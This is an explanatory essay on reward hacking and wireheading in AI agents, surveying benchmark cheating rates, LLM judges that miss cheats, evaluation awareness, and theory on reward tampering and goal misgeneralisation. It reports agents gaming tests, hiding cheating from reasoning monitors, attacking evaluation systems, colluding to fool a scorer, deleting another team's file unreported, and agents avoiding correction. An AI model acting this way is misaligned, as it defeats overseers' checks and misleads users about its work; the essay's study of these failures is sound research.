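METR measured how often agents cheat on tasks that can be solved honestly, which tests on impossible tasks do not measure. It found reward hacking by an early version of o3 in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software and research tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of difficult research tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

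Britain's AI Security Institute examined its cybersecurity tests a year later. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, but the rules limit which systems it may attack and how. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. The institute found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

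The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and describes the design. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

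| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

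Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than fooling tests. In one scenario, the agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The space was free, so the agent had succeeded by the obvious measure.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. The difference between 4.1 and 50.9 per cent is far too large to be explained by chance. The company alone doesn't explain it either, since Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

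An average over 25 scenarios can also hide very different patterns. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, and so would one that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in each scenario. The first model would be useless to a user who needed that one task. METR's results for o3 were uneven, like the first model's.

### What a cheating rate depends on

Reported rates of cheating depend partly on whether anyone notices it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles on which CAISI caught GPT-5 and o3 cheating. One found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all records and another in 3.4 per cent of successful ones. Kouremetis's own audit, which covered 22 models on 23 of the tasks, found it in 37.1 per cent of successes when the instructions did not forbid cheating. The average model passed 41.5 per cent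 of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The three audits covered different models and used different denominators, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the first would think the problem negligible.

Evaluators increasingly use language models to search for cheating, with mixed success. *EvilGenie* found that such a judge was highly effective in clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. On *ImpossibleBench*, however, the judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheats in single functions but only 42 to 65 per cent in large software projects. One agent kept the outdated behaviour that a faulty test demanded and called this "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

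Judges also rely on agents to describe what they are doing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes judges that read records of agents' work and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest ones. They caught 62 per cent of cheats when they could read the agent's written reasoning and 44 per cent when they could see only its actions. AISI found that the reasoning often did not mention the cheating. It presents its rates as lower bounds because the language model that searched its records may have missed some cases.

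Another approach is to plant exploits whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such exploits to existing tasks. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use the planted exploits, though agents may also find others.

Even a perfect count would only describe behaviour in a test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. This could bias the rate in either direction. The model might behave better because it expects an evaluator to read the record, or cheat more freely because it takes the task for a puzzle in which unconventional solutions are welcome. METR raises the second possibility, especially for cybersecurity tasks that already call for hacking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model can recognise an artificial situation it has not seen before.

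Recognising a test doesn't take much intelligence. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested simulated organisms in a separate environment and removed any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop reproducing there, but reproduced quickly in the main population. Similarly, a developer who penalises every cheat found in evaluations may get a model that cheats less or one that cheats where evaluators don't look, and a low rate of cheating in the evaluations isn't enough to tell which.

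The rates are therefore most useful for comparing models that took the same tests under the same conditions. They also show that a model can cheat and sometimes does. They don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use, where most tasks are not designed to elicit cheating. Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and 45 of its 3,607 reports concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many uneventful sessions took place for each one.

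### From GenProg to language-model agents

Agents can still pass tests without doing the task, as GenProg did. A sorting program that returns an empty list and a function with special cases for its tests both get a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. When o3 redefined "equal", its score stopped depending on the quality of its work, as happens when a program deletes the files of correct output.

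Language models find loopholes differently from GenProg. GenProg made small random changes to programs and kept those that passed more tests, so it reached a loophole only if some series of changes led there. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software testing, and if it can see the scoring code, it may write a working exploit at the first attempt. It can also switch to another exploit if one is blocked. When Kouremetis added a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test.

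Agents can also access more of a computer system than GenProg's candidates, which could delete files but had no internet connection to exploit. When AISI accidentally made one of its tasks impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and worked together to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer.

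Exploits can now spread without any further training. In GenProg, the candidate that deleted the files raised the scores of its whole generation by accident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether language-model agents copy each other's cheats, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Agents taking the instructions as a near-invitation to cheat, and an accepted cheat as confirmation, would not explain this.

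### Cheating by a model that knows better

The biggest apparent difference is that a language model can often tell that a shortcut is unwanted. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR argues that limited ability could explain earlier cases. The boat that circled in the lagoon had no concept of a race, so it could not have known it was doing anything wrong. Current models can describe what their designers want and still do something else, which METR takes as a sign that their goals differ from the user's.

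The evidence that models know they are cheating is uneven. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. An answer given afterwards also shows only that the model can classify the action when asked, not that it considered the question before acting. AISI found some clearer cases, in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

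The old explanation still holds for training. If a cheat passes the tests, the training algorithm makes it more probable, whether or not the model could have explained what was wrong with it. Understanding the designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, as in Bostrom's cases of perverse instantiation. Such understanding would not have stopped the boat from circling if the game score had remained its only reward.

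But a language model can understand and follow written instructions, so its cheating can sometimes be reduced without changing the grader. The researchers had to change GenProg's fitness function because it could not respond to instructions. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on single functions from 92 to 1 per cent, but this does not work reliably. When METR added a request to solve one task in the intended way, or not to cheat, it had almost no effect on o3, which still planned to cheat in most runs. o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that the model might have noticed. Four of Kouremetis's 22 models cheated more after a warning.

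It seems most accurate to say that two things go wrong in these cases. The tests reward work that does not do the task, which is the same fault as before. The model also acts against an instruction that it is able to understand, a failure that GenProg and the boat were too simple to have. Better tests would correct the first but would leave a model that still cheats wherever the tests have gaps. (*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports that heavy training on faulty graders can also lead to more serious misbehaviour, which is a separate question.)

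People who understand a task can also have a reason to cheat. METR paid human experts to attempt the same tasks, offering more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who exploited the scoring as the models did. A few others gained time by starting the clock late, an easier trick that was not available to the models.

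## Interfering with the reward signal

When o3 redefined "equal", it left the scorer's reasonable rule in place and changed how the scorer applied it. Researchers often call this kind of interference wireheading, a word that recalls experiments that put electrodes into rats' brains.

In an experiment described in the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat in an open test area. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received one. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that such stimulation acts as a reward. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on reward tampering that rats able to stimulate themselves by pressing a button soon became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. An animal's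 sense of reward normally steers it towards food and other things it needs, but the electrode supplied the reward without them.

Unlike the rats, which depended on experimenters to install the electrode, Eurisko could interfere with its reward signal without outside help. Douglas Lenat developed the program in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used rules of thumb called heuristics to search for new ideas in fields such as circuit design and a naval war game, and it could also write new heuristics. According to the journalist George Johnson, Eurisko scored each concept's worth on a scale up to 1,000 and recorded the concept's creator.

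Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) reports that H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote, quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not at first see what made it so good. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the program into protected code that the rest could not modify.

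Rewarding heuristics for good discoveries was sensible, and a better formula for their worth would not have stopped H59, because H59 could edit a list that the formula relied on. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) concludes more generally that wireheading needs a different remedy from other reward hacking. Designers can correct a badly specified reward by specifying it better, but to prevent wireheading they must build systems in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

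### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do if they could control their own observations. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and then chooses the best action. No computer could run it. Between the agent and its environment they placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, which can replace any observation with whatever the agent has programmed it to show. They considered four agents:

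- The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to observe a particular result as early as possible. It uses the box because the box can show this result sooner than the agent could bring it about.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to show a simple pattern.
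- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has programmed itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least $P$, since it earns 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if not. If it does not try, it expects at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

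$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

With $\bar{r} = 0.5$, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. With $\bar{r} = 0.9$, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user who can still reason and receive information, because the agent has to falsify only its reward. They also consider environments that can change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because the box supplies the maximum reward as long as the agent's code stays intact. An agent that controls its own reward might therefore not sit idle.

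These arguments are informal and concern agents with unlimited computing power that have already explored their environment. Trained agents may not pursue reward in this way. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only because it has no task other than learning, which also limits its use to a designer.

### When the observed reward may be false

An agent might do better if it took into account that its reward could be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this with a model in which every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ and an observed reward

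$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

The function $C_s$ describes what happens to the reward signal in state $s$. It may leave the signal unchanged in most states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum reward. The model does not depend on the cause of the error, so it also covers the boat that circled in the lagoon.

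"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true reward function. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

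Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.6 for each step it spends baking and 1 for each step in the shower. Two of the many possible worlds fit these observations:

| World | True reward for baking | True reward for showering |
|---|---|---|
| The observed rewards are correct | 0.6 | 1 |
| The true rewards are reversed | 0.4 | 0 |

The robot can't tell these worlds apart, so it has to follow the same policy in both. If it always showers, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.4 a step in the second. If it always bakes, the losses are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.2 a step in either world, which is half of the largest possible loss, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The proof of the theorem pairs every world with a reversed one in the same way, replacing each true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and choosing the corruption so that the observations stay the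 same.

Everitt and Krakovna's team did not find this surprising, because if anything may be corrupt, the observed reward is no evidence of the true one. But they also proved that an agent can fail badly when only two states are corrupt and many others offer a high true reward, even if it tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. In their example with ten states that might be corrupt, the agent's long-run regret can be 0.9 per step, where rewards never exceed 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best and cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

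The problem arises because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only while in that state. The robot can learn the reward for showering only through the sensor that the shower has damaged. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

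Suppose the house has a kitchen, a hall and a shower, all rewards are 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the information it receives there. In the kitchen and the hall, the robot learns that showering is worth 0. In the shower, it observes a reward of 1. If 1 were correct, both the kitchen and the hall would have to be corrupt, so the true reward must be 0. With only the kitchen and the shower, the robot would have one report of each value and couldn't tell which was correct.

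More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward from reports from more than $2q$ states, because the correct reports outnumber the false ones. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors. The theorem also requires that the agent can travel between all states.

This works when an error depends on where the agent is, as with the damaged sensor. It does not help when the sources share a mistake, as the judges of the hovering robot hand did. Some sources also cover fewer states than others. An agent that watches a person act learns mostly about states the person could soon reach, whereas stories can describe almost any situation.

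### Present and future reward functions

Lenat stopped H59 by blocking its access to part of the program. In a 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would always be enough, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues therefore looked for agent designs that would give the agent nothing to gain by tampering.

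Let $R_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, and $s_t$ the state at that step. An ordinary agent planning at step $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and the paper proposes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R_t(s_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R_k(s_t)$$

The first sum scores each future state with whatever reward function is in force at that time, while the second scores them all with the present reward function.

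The paper illustrates the difference with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the initial reward function is wrong, giving 1 for each rock in the area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects this to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also reach two squares that change these values directly. Suppose that there are two rocks and one diamond, and that the goal area has room for all of them. The final state then earns the following reward at each step:

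| Plan | By the reward function then in force | By the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both values to 1 and collect everything | 3 | 1 |
| Let the user correct the reward, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary agent chooses the second plan, which involves tampering. An agent that uses its present reward function chooses the first plan, because the present function still counts the diamond as −1 no matter how the agent changes the later values.

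However, this agent also has a reason to avoid the user. It predicts that the correction would make it collect the diamond, which its current reward function ranks last. By avoiding the user, it preserves a wrong reward function. Bostrom described this resistance to correction.

To remove this second incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should plan as if its current reward function would control all its future actions. It then expects to keep collecting rocks after meeting the user, so it has no reason to avoid them. Its normal route leads past the user, who corrects the reward, and the agent then collects the diamond as intended.

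This design has its own drawbacks. The agent may spend time pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again after a correction. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidental damage or prepare for foreseeable changes. The better design therefore depends on whether designers are more worried about accidents or about an agent that resists correction. The argument also relies on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

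This approach removes an incentive from the model's plans, so it would probably not prevent influence on the reward that involves no planning either. For example, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues that undesired biases, such as promoting a brand, can grow stronger when a reward model learns from a language model's own answers, even if the language model is unaware that it is in training.

An agent that judges futures by its present reward function can still falsify the information that the function receives. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The present reward function would give a high score to a future full of fake diamonds. One proposed solution is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its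 observations, since an agent that has added fake diamonds can know that they are not real.

The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the beliefs have to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends a similar approach and points out that an agent with an inaccurate model can fail in simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. None of these designs corrects a badly specified reward.

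### Tampering in experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for problems of this kind. In one, an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps into a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered. A separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

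Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning algorithms on the whole set of environments. Both became good at earning the visible reward, but did badly on the hidden score in environments where it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this and concede that the test may seem unfair. The agent can't tell from its reward alone that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The robot had the same problem with the shower, and the agent here has no second source of information.

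In another environment, the reward is correct but the agent can damage its own ability to act. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching gold and 5 for drinking whisky on the way, but after drinking, it acts at random most of the time. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the value of each choice as if the agent could act perfectly afterwards, so they favour drinking the whisky and then walking straight to the gold. The drunk agent is very unlikely to manage this. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function, as in the rocks and diamonds example, makes a similar assumption about its own future behaviour.

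Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of these environments in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. On the tomato task, GPT-5-mini had an average visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with using the bucket, but it is weak evidence of deliberate tampering because the prompts did not explain the task or the reward, and the visible reward was only about a quarter of the possible maximum. They also trained smaller models on some of the environments, but not this one.

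*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because the researchers could add or remove the opportunity to tamper. They used bounded rewards modelled on an appetite, which stops driving an animal once it has had enough. In a small grid with a locked door, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper and in 2 of 80 when they could. When the experiment was repeated with a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the tampering action, they solved it in 20 of 20 and 3 of 20 runs respectively. On another task, the researchers expected agents that could tamper to succeed in 6 of 20 runs, but none did. Bounding the reward therefore did not stop agents from choosing the easier source of it.

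*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of reward tampering by language models. *Alignment Tampering* cites it as evidence that language models can alter files that define a reward function, but adds that training did not use those files. The alterations therefore could not have raised the reward that trained the models.

In later work, the Qwen model that learned to overwrite the function running its tests changed the process that determined its own training reward. It had access to the function and earned reward by overwriting it, and therefore did not need the foresight of Ring and Orseau's ideal agents.

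## Whether training on a reward makes an agent pursue reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has earned reward, as it did when the Qwen model overwrote the function running its tests. The claim that the trained agent chooses its actions in order to get reward is a separate one. People often conflate the two, but the difference matters once training ends. An agent that has learned a habit will probably keep it when nobody is grading, while one that pursues reward may stop.

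### What the reward hypothesis claims

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) quotes it, everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as a claim about any goal a designer might conceive of. The hypothesis is therefore about what a reward can express, and it doesn't imply that designers will find the right reward or that an agent trained on it will adopt the goal behind it.

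The claim that rewards can express goals holds only under certain conditions. A reward is a single number, so it makes all outcomes comparable on a single scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that this excludes some goals. For example, a designer may think that no number of clean rooms could make up for one injured child, but the total reward for enough clean rooms will exceed any finite penalty for the injury.

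*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward "at least implicitly". An agent can do this without any notion of reward. The Lego arm, for example, learned to stack without observing its reward.

### Turner's argument and the replies

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. The argument is mainly about policy gradient methods. Reward changes the policy during training, but the policy need not aim to get reward. Switching off the reward after training would not change how the policy acts.

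In Turner's example, a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and a person then presses a button that delivers reward. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, probably something like recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if the robot had already acted on such a plan. The robot might later work out what the button does and still have no reason to seize it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead of rubbish.

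Selecting agents for high reward may not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward, such as rubbish reaching the bin. Similarly, natural selection favours leaving many descendants, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about maximising their number of descendants.

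Some replies depend on the type of agent. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports Gwern Branwen's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward of many possible plans and carries out the best one, like Ring and Orseau's ideal agent, aims at reward by design. *Two notions of a goal* adds that learning and acting are separate only in an agent that stops learning at deployment. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once, so switching off the reward would affect what it does later.

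The most important reply for current systems is that language models learn about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. The rubbish robot starts with no concept of reward, so early training can't strengthen plans to get it. A language model, however, may reason about what its grader will check, and if this improves its answers, training will strengthen the habit. Turner later accepted this point and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though still not the default.

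### The right reward and the wrong goal

If an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward, it can pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

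To test whether the agent was aiming for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Training had also produced a second network, called the critic, to estimate future return. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin, with the agent moving right and the critic valuing positions near the wall.

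An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. The reward function had not changed, but the agent now sometimes earned nothing for running to the end. To make this change, however, the designers had to know that the coin's position was the problem.

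In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Some also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were carrying.

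An agent has to remain competent for this to count as goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by asking whether a path $\tau$ through the environment looks more like the work of an agent with some goal or of a fixed rule with none. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability that the agent pursues the reward function $R$, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that such an agent would take the path $\tau$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the path is on average more probable for such an agent than for one following a fixed rule, but the agent earns little of the actual reward. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing some reward function, and 7 per cent for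 an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that could see its own reward and still pursued something else. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, earning a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though the repeated penalties would have given an agent pursuing reward every reason to stop.

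Shah and colleagues also found the effect without reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, in which it had to request the value of each unknown. When it was then given 6 + 2 to evaluate, its first output was "What's 6?"

In principle, the two kinds of failure are easy to tell apart. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored well on its training reward, while an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on its training reward. But it can be hard to know what a real system's training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early model trained on human judgements, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. However, the people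 who judged its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded such advice.

Researchers deliberately produced many of these examples, so the examples show that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not how common it is.

### What the views predict

Agents with quite different aims can behave identically in training. They should differ when circumstances change:

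| What the agent learned to pursue | If it believes the grader now wants something else | If it believes nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer intended | Keeps doing what the designer intended | Keeps doing what the designer intended |
| Something else that went with reward in training | Keeps pursuing it | Keeps pursuing it |
| Reward | Does what the grader now wants | Has no reason of its own to do the task as intended |

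An agent might also seek reward as a means to another goal. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that has an undesired goal and knows its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. It would satisfy the grader only as long as doing so protected its goal.

The agents that ran past the coin and those that followed the wrong partner fit the second row. But they were small networks that had not been trained on text about training, so their behaviour doesn't establish what a language model would do.

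### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tested the first of these changes of circumstance on language models. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that always adds a command to skip difficult tests may just have learned a trick, but it is seeking reward if it would stop when it learned that the tests no longer counted.

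If a prompt tells a model what the grader wants, the model may recognise the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI acting on that information.

They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. Early attempts that described only one party's preference had failed, because models assumed that everyone else shared it. With opposed preferences, a model can't please both. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure of reward-seeking is

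$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means that the model's choices favour the grader. Log odds are more useful here than a plain difference in rates, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent can't get much closer to that limit.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because that training had not been fully effective.

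They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that targeted only capability, with no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training when averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. There was much less change in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, so it is unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

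Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The formula gives a gap of about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version already broke its promise in most runs before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task had little effect on its behaviour, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it honest. Convincing a model that honesty earns reward could therefore be useful, but the honesty may last only as long as the belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify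 reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

Models that had learned to cheat shifted even further towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they routinely altered the test files. When choosing between two equivalent ways of writing code, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering tests would not explain the increase.

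These results count against the view that reward leaves behind only habits and goals unrelated to the grader. They don't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, the claim Turner doubted, because a model that satisfied its grader to protect another goal would produce the same results. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the models lacked the safety training that normally comes before release. The experiments also didn't test what happens when a model believes nobody is grading.

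If reward-seeking is common, it may be harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's mistake. Moving the coin corrected that mistake because running to the right then earned nothing. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly guesses what its grader will reward will also earn high reward in every new training situation, so more varied training may not distinguish it from a model that shares its designers' aims.

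### When cheating spreads

Learning to exploit a reward can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with graders. When narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, a model trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

In a November 2025 study, "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks whose graders had exploitable flaws. They reported that the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the study's design and repeat its main steps in *Shallow Beliefs*.

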